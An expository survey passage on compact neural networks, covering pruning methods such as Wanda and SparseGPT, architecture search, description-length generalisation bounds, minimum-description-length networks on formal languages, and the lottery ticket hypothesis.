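# Compact neural networks found by pruning or architecture search: generalisation, preserved behaviour and inspection

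## How neural networks are made compact

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a constant called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Two networks with identical layers can do entirely different jobs if their weights differ.

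To set a network's weights, a training program runs examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows with the errors) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A network could reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so researchers measure performance on a held-out test set, which is data kept out of training. Generalisation means performance on data that was not used to train or select the network. Large language models train by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is low when it gave the actual next token a high probability. Perplexity, a common score for language models, is the same loss on another scale, so lower is also better.

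Large networks take a lot of memory and energy to run. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) point out in *SparseGPT* that a language model with 175 billion weights takes up at least 320 gigabytes, so it needs five or more high-end graphics processors just to hold it. Moving the weights around uses energy too. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) report in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* that fetching one number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, compared with 0.9 for adding two such numbers.

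A compact network does the same job as a larger one, or nearly the same job, at a smaller size. Size usually means the number of weights, but it can also mean description length, the number of bits needed to write the network down exactly under a fixed code. Engineers make compact networks by cutting down a large trained network (the parent model, or dense model), by forcing most weights to zero during training, or by searching for a small design from the start.

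### Pruning, step by step

Pruning means deleting weights, or larger parts, from a network. The idea dates from the late 1980s, and Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, who surveyed 81 papers, found that nearly all the methods derive from one recipe:

1. Train the network until the loss stops falling.
2. Give every weight a score for how much it seems to matter.
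3. Set the lowest-scoring weights to zero and hold them there.
4. Train the surviving weights a little more, to recover lost performance.
5. Go back to step 2 until the network is small enough.

Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, so 60% sparsity leaves 40% of the weights.

Han and colleagues developed the modern version of this method. They deleted every weight whose absolute value fell below a threshold, which they set for each layer from the spread of its weights, and then retrained the network. AlexNet, an image classifier, shrank from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, a sparsity of about 89%, and its error rate stayed at 42.8%. A single large cut followed by retraining reduced the number of weights fivefold before accuracy fell, while several smaller rounds reduced it ninefold. Some neurons ended up with no incoming or no outgoing connections, and these could also be removed.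 Retraining the pruned AlexNet took 173 hours, more than twice the 75 hours of the original training.

That much computation is usually impractical for a model with billions of weights. Many recent methods therefore prune a trained model only once, using a small sample of text, and then either stop or add a short repair step.

### What to delete

Unstructured pruning deletes individual low-scoring weights, wherever they are in the network. Structured pruning removes whole components, such as neurons or layers. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, applied both kinds to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 32 layers. Halving its depth left 16 layers of the original width. Cutting its width kept all 32 layers but shortened the vector passed between them from 4,096 numbers to 3,072 and also narrowed the inside of each layer. Unstructured pruning kept every dimension and set half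 the entries in the pruned weight matrices to zero. All three pruned models have about 4.5 billion non-zero weights.

They don't run equally fast, though. Multiplying by zero takes a processor as long as any other multiplication unless its hardware can skip zeros. Xu and colleagues measured no speed-up from unstructured sparsity on Google's TPU chips. Some NVIDIA chips can skip zeros in a regular pattern of two in every four consecutive weights. But removing smaller units preserves more of the parent network's abilities. After equal retraining, the best unstructured model averaged 68.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for the half-depth model.

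Whole layers can be removed from a transformer, the design behind current language models, only because each layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. A layer that adds little can therefore be removed without changing much. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) first choose how many layers to remove, say eight. For every run of eight consecutive layers, they measure the angle between the vector going in and the vector coming out, averaged over many texts. They then delete the run with the smallest angle and connect the layers on either side. The layer after the gap now receives vectors somewhat different from those it received in training, and a little further training can correct for the mismatch.

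Many large models also use mixture-of-experts layers, each of which holds many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token and weights their outputs. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by multiplying the router's weight by the size of the expert's output and averaging over the tokens routed to that expert. Because the average excludes all other tokens, an expert that the router rarely picks can still score high if it contributes a lot when picked. The procedure deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, and the router then chooses among those that remain, as *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) describes.

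### Scoring single weights

The oldest score for a single weight w is its magnitude, |w|: small weights go first. It ignores the inputs. A large weight on an input that hardly ever departs from zero does very little, and language models make this a practical problem, because in models above roughly six billion weights a few inputs run about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed Wanda, which multiplies the weight's magnitude by the norm of its input:

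score = |w| × ‖x‖

The norm ‖x‖ measures how large the input tends to be. It is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over a sample of text.

For example, a neuron might have weights of 0.9 and 0.3 on inputs with norms of 0.1 and 2.0. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.3 because it is the smaller weight. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by the norm of its input, which gives scores of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6, so it removes the 0.9. Wanda works better in this case because it removes a contribution of size 0.09 from the neuron's sum, rather than 0.6.

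Wanda compares weights separately within each neuron, so every neuron in a layer loses the same share of its incoming weights. Sun and colleagues found that in language models this worked better than ranking all of a layer's weights together, but they saw no such advantage in image classifiers.

The norms are computed from a sample of text called the calibration data, which can be very small. Sun and colleagues used 128 sequences from a web corpus. With a different sample, Wanda may delete different weights. If the first input in the example had a norm of 1.0 on computer code, the scores there would be 0.9 and 0.6, and Wanda would keep the weight it deleted before. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) reports substantial differences in performance between calibration sets, whereas earlier work had suggested that pruning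 was fairly robust to the choice. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) attributes the apparent robustness to averaging over general benchmarks, which can hide a sample's effect on particular abilities.

Both scores leave the surviving weights as they were. SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, also adjusts them. It treats each layer as a separate problem: choose which weights to zero, and new values for the rest, so that the layer's outputs on the calibration data change as little as possible. In symbols, find the mask M and the new weights Ŵ that minimise

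‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

W holds the layer's original weights, and X holds the layer's inputs on the calibration data. M has a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete, and the number of 1s is fixed in advance. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the layer's outputs before and after pruning.

Suppose the second input of the two-input neuron is always 20 times the first. Deleting the weight 0.9 then leaves the output unchanged if the other weight rises from 0.3 to 0.345, because the second input can make up for the first's lost contribution. Real inputs are less closely correlated, and finding the best mask and the best weights jointly is computationally intractable for large layers. SparseGPT approximates the solution by working through the weight matrix column by column and, after each deletion,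 adjusting the weights it has not yet reached to offset the error. If one ignores how the inputs vary together, SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of Wanda's.

The choice of score has a large effect on accuracy. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B without any retraining, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% under magnitude pruning, to 54.2% under Wanda and to 54.9% under SparseGPT. Wanda and SparseGPT remain in regular use, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used both to prune recent reasoning models in *To Reason but Not to Stop*. Both methods are designed to keep each layer's outputs steady on a small sample, but small errors in many layers can add up to a large change in what the whole model writes.

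### Healing and distillation

Healing is the short further training that follows the removal of part of a network. Gromov and colleagues used 164 or 328 million tokens for it, while Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, mostly used one million on much smaller models.

After light pruning, healing (further training) can matter more than how the removed layers were chosen. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compared several ways of choosing layers, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With a quarter of the layers removed, healed models performed almost the same whichever method was used. With half removed, healing did not make up for a bad choice. The best method scored 42.2, a method based on the similarity of a layer's input and output scored 31.2, and random choice scored 20.5.

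Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, rather than training it only on the original data. Dhoka and colleagues use a form of distillation to heal a pruned model, training it on answers that its unpruned parent generates.

### Sparsity during training

A network can also be made sparse during training, without first training a dense one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models from scratch and, after every training step, zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough, so the network's connections can change throughout training.

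Dynamic sparse training keeps the number of connections fixed but changes which ones are active. At regular intervals it drops the least important connections and activates an equal number elsewhere, either at random or where the loss would fall fastest. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, found that in language models the loss jumps after each exchange. The standard training algorithm scales each weight's step by that weight's history, and a new connection has none, so its first steps are about three times too large. Most of the problem goes away when new connections are introduced gently.

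### Architecture search

Pruning whole components from a network yields a smaller architecture, meaning its layers, their sizes and their connections. Architecture search looks for a good architecture directly. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) divides the process into three parts. The search space is the set of allowed designs, which can number from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰. A small space built around known good designs is quick to search but unlikely to contain anything unexpected. The search method determines which designs to try. The performance estimate predicts how good each design is, preferably without training it in full, for instance by training it briefly and extrapolating.

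Evolution is one such search method. Each cycle starts with a population of, say, 50 scored architectures. The algorithm copies one of the better ones and mutates it, perhaps by removing a layer or narrowing another from 128 neurons to 96. It evaluates the mutant by training it for a while and testing it on validation data, which is kept separate from the training examples. In the selection step, the algorithm adds the mutant to the population and removes a poor or old member, and then the cycle repeats. To favour compact networks, the designer subtracts a penalty for size from the score or rejects anything above a set number of weights. Designers can also use evolution to choose what to prune, as in EvoPress, which *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) describes as a search over subsets of layers.

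Architecture search uses validation data to choose between candidate networks, so the same data cannot also serve as a held-out test. After thousands of comparisons, the chosen network's score may be partly due to chance on those particular examples.

### Three questions, and two meanings of "faithful"

Anyone replacing a large network with a compact one needs to know whether the compact network works on new data and behaves like the model it replaces. They also need to know whether people can still understand its internals by inspecting them, since the pressure for compactness may make that impossible.

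The word "faithful" has different meanings in answers to the last two questions. A compact model is faithful to its parent if it gives the same outputs, including mistakes, which is usually called fidelity. An explanation is faithful to a model if it describes what the model actually computes. Gao and colleagues use the word in this second sense for circuits, small subsets of a network's parts that supposedly carry out one task. They tested their circuits by ablation, which replaces a part's activity with a constant such as its average. The model could still do the task with everything outside the circuit ablated, but did badly with only the circuit ablated. A pruned model could match its parent on every input even if the accepted explanation of how it works was wrong, and an explanation could be correct for a model that behaves nothing like its parent.

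## When a small network can be expected to generalise

Many people expect small neural networks to generalise better than large ones, just as a straight line that passes near fifty points usually predicts the next point better than a curve that passes through all of them. A network with little room to store its training examples has to learn some regularity in them, and regularities tend to hold for new examples too. Learning theory has a precise version of this argument, but it measures a network's size in bits, and most papers on pruning report size in other ways.

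### Three measures of size

A network's parameter count is the number of weights in its architecture, including those that are zero, while its non-zero count excludes them. Its description length is the number of bits needed to describe the network.

Pruning changes these numbers by very different amounts. A network with 10 million weights stored at 16 bits each takes up 160 million bits. If 90% of the weights are deleted individually, the parameter count is still 10 million, because the zeros keep their places in the matrices, but the non-zero count falls to 1 million. The description length falls to about 20.7 million bits, of which 16 million store the values of the surviving weights and 4.7 million record which weights survived.

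The 4.7 million comes from counting. Picking out one of K equally likely possibilities takes log₂ K bits, and for a choice of a share q out of N weights this is approximately

N × [q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q))]

With q = 0.1 the bracket equals 0.469. If the surviving weights were rounded to 4 bits each, their values would take 4 million bits, less than the record of their positions. A "lottery ticket", a sparse subnetwork that can train well on its own, needs the same record to specify where it lies in the large network. Specifying whole layers takes far fewer bits. A run of eight consecutive layers in a 32-layer model can start in only 25 places, so five bits are enough to identify it.

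A network with few non-zero weights can still memorise its training data. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples with yes-or-no labels. Someone could write the labels as 1,000 binary digits after "0." and use the result as a single weight, with a few more units to read off the right digit for each example. The network would have a handful of non-zero weights and perfect training accuracy, but it would be useless on any other example. The problem shows up only in the description length, since that one weight takes 1,000 bits to write down. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, point out that a whole corpus could in principle fit into one weight this way.

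Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) concede in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* that ordinary training would most probably never find such a weight, and 16 bits are too few to store one. But a million 16-bit weights can together store 16 million bits, more than the 12 million or so needed for the labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

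Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, tested whether sparse networks can hold memorised data. They trained a 56-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing some or all of the labels with random ones. A network trained on completely random labels can fit them only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They could still delete half of such a network's weights with essentially no loss of training accuracy. Networks trained with a larger share of random labels lost accuracy sooner, but only at higher sparsities. So 50% sparsity is not evidence that a network has learned anything general.

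The opposite case also exists: a network with many non-zero weights and a very short description. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compute all the weights of a network, θ, from a much shorter list of numbers, w:

θ = θ₀ + Pw

The starting weights θ₀ and the matrix P are random but fixed in advance, and training adjusts only w. A receiver with the same random number generator therefore needs only w to reconstruct the network. Lotfi and colleagues also round the entries of w to a few levels and give the most common levels the shortest codes. One of their handwritten-digit classifiers took 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits, although the method does not set any weights to zero.

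### From a short description to a low error

The argument starts with a network chosen without looking at the data. Suppose the n training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as new examples. The training error, the share of training examples the network gets wrong, is then like the share of heads in n tosses of a coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error (the chance of getting a new example wrong) exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

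Real training chooses the network after looking at the data, which breaks the argument. Among enough candidates, some will fit the examples by luck, and training favours those. The remedy is an allowance for every network that training might have chosen. Fix a code before anyone sees the data, so that each network has its own string of bits and no string is the beginning of another. Then choose an overall failure probability δ, and give a network with a string of L bits the share δ × 2^(−L). Under any such code the numbers 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, no network exceeds its own limit, and that includes whichever one training picks. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the Occam bound:

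true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With a million examples and δ = 0.01, a network of 10,000 bits has a true error at most 0.06 above its training error. At 100,000 bits the allowance is 0.19, and at a million bits it is 0.59. At 10 million bits it is 1.86, which guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1. The allowance reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits per training example. For the pruned network described above, the record of which weights survived brings the allowance to 1.27, not counting the bits needed to store their values.

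The bound holds only if the code was fixed beforehand. Someone who picks the code after training can assign the trained network a one-bit string, which makes the formula meaningless. The code may draw on other data, though. When Lotfi and colleagues described a CIFAR-10 classifier by its differences from a network already trained on ImageNet, their upper limit on its error fell from 58.2% to 35.1%. Following earlier work, they also trained the starting network on part of CIFAR-10 and computed the bound on the rest, which lowered the limit to 16.6%. But almost all the learning then happened while training the starting network, which is treated as fixed when the bound is calculated, so the result was little more than an ordinary test on held-out data.

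The same reasoning applies to choosing among finished networks with validation data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses it to explain why AI agents that do machine-learning research overfit their validation data so little. If the validation data only determine which of M options, listed in advance, is chosen, then L is log₂ M. An architecture search over 10²⁰ designs, all trained on data separate from the validation set, therefore has L = 67 bits. With 10,000 validation examples and δ = 0.01, the chosen network's true error is at most 0.05 above its validation error.

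A network with a long description may still generalise well. Lotfi and colleagues note that larger models tend to generalise better, even though their own bounds favour models with fewer parameters. The bound applies only to the compact network, so it guarantees nothing about a parent model that behaves differently.

### Bounds for real networks

A generalisation bound is vacuous if it allows an error as high as guessing would give. Most early bounds for neural networks were vacuous by orders of magnitude. Zhou and colleagues used standard pruning to obtain the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet.

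Zhou and colleagues' smaller experiment used MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They deleted all but 1.5% of a network's 431,000 weights and stored the rest at 4 bits each, which gave a file of 8.1 kibibytes. The weights' values take up only about 3.2 kibibytes, and most of the file records which weights were kept. Small random changes to the weights hardly affected the network's answers, so some of the information in their exact values was unnecessary. Subtracting it gave an effective size of 6.2 kibibytes. From this they calculated, with 95% confidence, that the network's error rate on new digits was at most 46%, compared with 90% for guessing.

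On ImageNet, the compressed network had an effective size of 350 kibibytes, and the upper bound on its error rate was 96.5%. The bound isn't vacuous, because guessing among 1,000 categories gives an error rate of 99.9%, but it is far above the pruned network's validation error of about 40%.

Lotfi and colleagues used much shorter descriptions to lower the MNIST bound to 11.6% and the ImageNet bound to 93.5%. They also tested whether description length separates learning from memorising. On CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, every bound they computed was 100%, and the networks that fit those labels took more bits to describe than the training data. Convolutional networks, which detect local patterns, normally fit CIFAR-10 with a shorter description than fully connected networks of the same parameter count. They lost that advantage when the researchers removed the local patterns by shuffling the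 pixels. Description length therefore reflects structure in the data, which 50% sparsity did not do in the random-label experiment.

Bounds are harder to obtain for language models because the models are so large. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous ones. Its method restricts the changes made in training to products of thin matrices, then computes those matrices from a short list of numbers, much as in the image work. A model compressed this severely writes poor text, and the bound covers only the compressed model. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) avoids this problem by counting tokens instead of documents as the data points. That makes n far larger, which allows a longer description of the model, and the bounds extend to LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. Tokens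 in the same document aren't independent, so the proof needs an inequality other than Hoeffding's.

Someone who has fresh test data doesn't need any of these bounds. For one finished network and 10,000 new examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 0.015 at δ = 0.01, whatever the network's size. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee for adaptors, which are small sets of added weights that specialise a language model, here for judging text. The guarantees based on description length became tighter as the adaptors became shorter. The guarantees based on validation data were about the same for adaptors that performed equally well, even when their lengths differed a thousandfold. A held-out test is therefore a simpler and much tighter way to check whether a network generalises, and compression bounds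 are most useful for explaining why it does.

If the explanation is right, networks with longer descriptions should show larger gaps between training and test error. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, checked this on 540 image classifiers. They estimated description length from the training run:

1. Train the network on a first block of examples.
2. Count the bits needed to encode the next block's labels using the network's predictions.
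3. Add that block to the training data, train further, and repeat until the data run out.
4. From the total, subtract the bits that the same labels cost under the final network.

If the training algorithm meets a condition that Yang and colleagues could not check directly, the remainder is on average at least as large as the final network's description length. On CIFAR-10, the remainder had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, compared with 0.08 for an earlier estimate of the information stored in the weights.

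The high correlation is not very surprising, because the remainder is calculated from errors on examples that the network had not yet trained on, so it is already close to a measure of generalisation. The paper's formal guarantee adds little, because its code also has to record which examples were used for training. There are so many ways to split the data that the bits needed to record the split are enough to raise the error bound to 100%.

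### When new data differ from the training data

The Occam bound assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. It guarantees nothing under distribution shift, and a preference for short descriptions can even do harm then, because the shortest rule that fits the training data may be a shortcut that works only on the training distribution.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when this should happen. They treat learning as a search for the shortest total message, which consists of a rule and then the labels encoded with the rule's help:

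total bits = bits for the rule + N × average bits per label

Suppose the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds were photographed over water. A rule based on the background might take 1,000 bits to describe and leave 0.5 bits per label to encode. A rule based on the bird's shape might take 21,000 bits and leave 0.3 bits per label. The total message lengths are equal at 100,000 training examples. With fewer examples, the background rule gives the shorter message, so a learner that minimises message length will use it.

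Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image had a colour that partly predicted the answer, and in some runs it also had a small watermark from a bank of patterns. The relation of colour and watermark to the answer varied between the environments the images came from. Networks trained on small sets relied on colour, and those trained on larger sets relied on the digit's shape. When watermarks were present, networks trained on still larger sets relied on them instead of shape. Watermarks predict better than shape within the training environments but can fail in a new one. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

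A preference for short descriptions thus encouraged one bad rule and delayed another. Marty and colleagues designed their features to be separable, so the switches would probably be less clean in natural images. But the colour rule is a compact solution that could satisfy an Occam bound and still fail when the mix of environments changes.

The bound also covers only the average error. If one input in a thousand belongs to a rare type, a network can get every such input wrong and add just 0.001 to its error rate.

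### Description length as a training objective

Instead of measuring description length after training, one can minimise it during training. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, selects the network H that minimises

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the data D with the help of its predictions. A symbol to which the network gave probability q costs log₂(1/q) bits, so |D:H| is the usual training loss added up over the data. Memorising an example is worthwhile under this objective only if it saves more bits of data than it adds to the network.

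Standard training controls complexity with cruder penalties. L1 regularisation adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and L2 adds a multiple of the sum of their squares. Both penalise weights by magnitude, regardless of how many digits they have.

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) measures a network's complexity by the number of bits needed to encode it. Each weight is written as a fraction, with one bit for the sign followed by the numerator and the denominator. Each of these whole numbers is encoded as a 1 for every binary digit it has, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The number 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 1110101. The weight 1/10 takes 13 bits. The weight 0.02234 is smaller, so L1 and L2 regularisation penalise it less, but it takes 57 bits because as a fraction it is 1117/50,000. The code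 also covers the number of units, their connections and the function each unit applies, and simpler functions take fewer bits.

However, |H| changes in jumps. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 lengthens its encoding from 13 bits to 51, so gradient descent has no smooth slope to follow. Lan and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary algorithm.

### Evolving networks from random starts

Their networks were recurrent, so they read a sequence one symbol at a time and carried information forward between steps. Any unit could connect to any other, and mutations could add or remove units and connections, alter weights, or change a unit's function. Evolution began with 125,000 random networks and ran for 25,000 generations. Each evolutionary step drew two networks at random and replaced the one with the higher |H| + |D:H| with a mutated copy of the other.

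Most of the tasks were formal languages, sets of strings that follow an exact rule. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, contains every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network has to predict each next symbol, so it must count the a's to know when the b's will end. Memorising is easy to detect in such tasks, because a network that has learned the rule will work on strings of any length.

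An evolutionary search found a network for aⁿbⁿ using 500 training strings, in which n was never above 22, and the network made no mistakes on the next thousand values of n. One of its units is a counter that goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. The network is so small that Lan and colleagues could trace every unit's value through a string of any length and prove that its predictions are correct for all n, to within a tiny rounding error. They gave a similar proof for a network that adds binary numbers, trained on 400 pairs of numbers up to 20.

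For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations, some with L1 or L2 regularisation. The best of these got 99.8% of the predictable symbols right on aⁿbⁿ, but its average loss was about twice the optimum. On addition, the best scored 79.4%. Lan and colleagues chose the best evolved and standard networks by their test results, which inflates the scores of both. When they selected by training score instead, one of the evolved networks dropped from 100% to 97.6%.

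Evolution didn't always find the correct network. Dyck-2 is the language of correctly nested strings with two kinds of brackets, so a network must remember which kind was opened last. Lan and colleagues built a network by hand that does this, with a total of 147,804 bits on 20,000 training strings. The lowest total evolution reached was 148,497 bits, so the correct network scored better on the objective but the search failed to find it.

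### Starting from a correct network

An objective can also fail by ranking a wrong network above a correct one, in which case better search would make the result worse. Lan and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in an LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network. They set its weights by hand so that it handled aⁿbⁿ perfectly, and trained the same architecture by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations. The best trained network made its first mistake at n = 73 and reached 77.3% accuracy on strings up to n = 1,500. Under L1 and L2, some networks close to the perfect one scored better but performed worse. Under description length, the perfect network scored best among the networks near it. The comparison covered only a two-dimensional slice of the possible weights, so a wrong network with a better score could exist elsewhere.

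Abudy and colleagues extended the test to free-form networks and six languages. The languages were aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Dyck-1 (which has one kind of bracket), Dyck-2, an arithmetic language of nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and Toy English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language they had a network that predicts perfectly. Four of these networks came from earlier evolutionary runs or hand design, and they built the other two by hand. In the main experiment they placed one copy of the perfect network among random ones, evolved both architecture and weights, and compared four objectives. In the runs without regularisation, networks could be at most three times the size of the perfect one.

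The table gives each final network's description length and its test gap, the amount by which its loss on test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum. A dagger marks networks that assigned zero probability to a symbol that occurred. This makes the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced the zeros with a tiny positive number.

| Language | Perfect network | Description length | L1 | L2 | No regularisation |
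|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 bits | 139 bits, 0.1% | 460 bits, 0.2%† | 600 bits, 11.4%† | 430 bits, 13.0%† |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 bits | 241 bits, 0.0% | 366 bits, 0.1% | 602 bits, 3.2%† | 736 bits, 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 bits | 113 bits, 0.1% | 753 bits, 7.5%† | 1,140 bits, 10.7%† | 353 bits, 15.1%† |
| Dyck-2 | 579 bits | 327 bits, 2.0% | 1,629 bits, 16.1%† | 2,248 bits, 21.3%† | 1,757 bits, 12.5%† |
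| Arithmetic | 967 bits | 431 bits, −0.4% | 1,268 bits, 1.0%† | 1,200 bits, 1.4%† | 3,004 bits, 7.0%† |
| Toy English | 870 bits | 414 bits, 2.0%† | 1,215 bits, 12.6%† | 1,330 bits, 21.0%† | 2,625 bits, 39.4%† |

Using description length as the objective gave the smallest networks and the lowest test loss in every language. Under the other objectives, the search usually moved away from a perfect network that was in the population from the start. On Dyck-1, for example, the search with L1 ended with a network more than six times as long. Its training loss was 3.6% below the optimum and its test loss 7.5% above, as one would expect if the network had memorised chance patterns in its training sample.

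However, minimising description length didn't always keep the correct solution. On Dyck-2, the final network is wrong but has the better total, because it is 252 bits shorter than the perfect network and encodes the training data only 9 bits worse. Marty and colleagues describe this trade-off. The 9 bits would grow in proportion to the data, so with forty times as many strings they would come to about 350, enough to give the perfect network the better total. That would be 20,000 strings, the number Lan and colleagues used in 2021, when the correct Dyck-2 network had the better score. On Toy English, the objective cut the network by more than half, and the resulting network gave zero probability to a word that can occur.

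In a second experiment, every network started as a copy of the perfect network, and evolution could change only weights and biases. With description length as the objective, the test gap was at most 0.1% in five languages and 0.8% in Toy English, with no zero-probability errors. L1 and L2 again gave much larger gaps on Toy English, at 12.7% and 39.3%. But on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the results for all four objectives were within 0.2% of the optimum, so much of the earlier gap in those languages came from letting evolution add units and connections.

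A third experiment used gradient descent, so it could not use description length as an objective. Training with L1 or L2 from perfect or nearly perfect weights for three languages raised the test loss each time, by up to about 4%. Abudy and colleagues tried only one strength for each penalty, and a weaker one might have raised the loss less.

Every 2025 run started with a perfect network present, so these results are evidence about which networks score best under each objective. They are much weaker evidence that evolution could find the correct networks unaided. The best evidence for that is the 2021 work, where evolution succeeded from random starts on counting and addition but not on Dyck-2. The bracket-language tests were also fairly easy, since they used strings of at most 10 symbols while training strings could have up to 200.

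The Occam bound does not explain the success of these networks either. For a 113-bit network and 500 training strings, it still allows a gap of 0.29 between training error and true error at δ = 0.01. The firm guarantees come from the 2021 proofs, which were possible because the networks had so few units. Scaling the method up will be hard without a smooth substitute for |H|. Each evolutionary run in 2025 used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, even though the largest network in the table would fit in 400 bytes.

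## Do pruned networks work on new data?

Pruned networks usually work on new data that resemble their training data. Image classifiers can often lose 80 to 90% of their weights without becoming less accurate on test data, and some become slightly more accurate. The evidence comes from held-out tests because most pruned networks are far too large for the kind of proof that Lan and colleagues gave for aⁿbⁿ.

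It is harder to explain why pruned networks are accurate on new data. A pruned network has fewer weights than its parent, but it also has a particular pattern of connections, weight values inherited from the parent, and usually a longer training history. Any of these could explain its accuracy, and researchers have tried to separate their effects by removing one at a time.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

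Early experience suggested that pruned networks are hard to train from scratch. When researchers kept the surviving connections but gave them new random weights, the pruned network usually reached a lower accuracy than its parent. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that the new weights were the problem. They hypothesised that a dense network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork that can be trained alone to the same accuracy, at least as fast, if it keeps its original starting weights.

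To state this exactly, let θ₀ be the starting weights of the dense network. Ordinary training brings the network to its lowest validation loss after j steps, with test accuracy a. If m is a mask of 1s and 0s, as in SparseGPT, then m ⊙ θ₀ is a subnetwork with its original starting weights. Training that subnetwork, with the zeros held fixed, brings it to its lowest validation loss after j′ steps, with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that there is a mask for which

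j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and m has far fewer 1s than the network has weights.

Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. They find tickets by iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding:

1. Give the network random weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train it.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to their saved values in θ₀.
5. Train the subnetwork, and go back to step 3 until it is small enough.

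Seven rounds leave about 21% of the weights, since 0.8⁷ is 0.21. Han and colleagues used much the same loop without step 4, so their surviving weights kept their trained values. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) note in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* that rewinding to weights saved slightly after the start of training often works better than rewinding to θ₀.

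Frankle and Carbin first tried this on handwritten digits, with a network of 266,000 weights. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Test accuracy was a little over 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's when 13.5% of the weights remained, and returned to the full network's level when 3.6% remained.

The control networks kept each ticket's mask but started from new random weights. Their accuracy fell below the parent's when 21.1% of the weights remained, whereas the tickets' accuracy did not fall below it until 2.9% remained. The pattern of connections alone therefore could not explain the tickets' success, but it may have helped. In two small convolutional networks, accuracy held steady or improved under moderate pruning despite the new weights.

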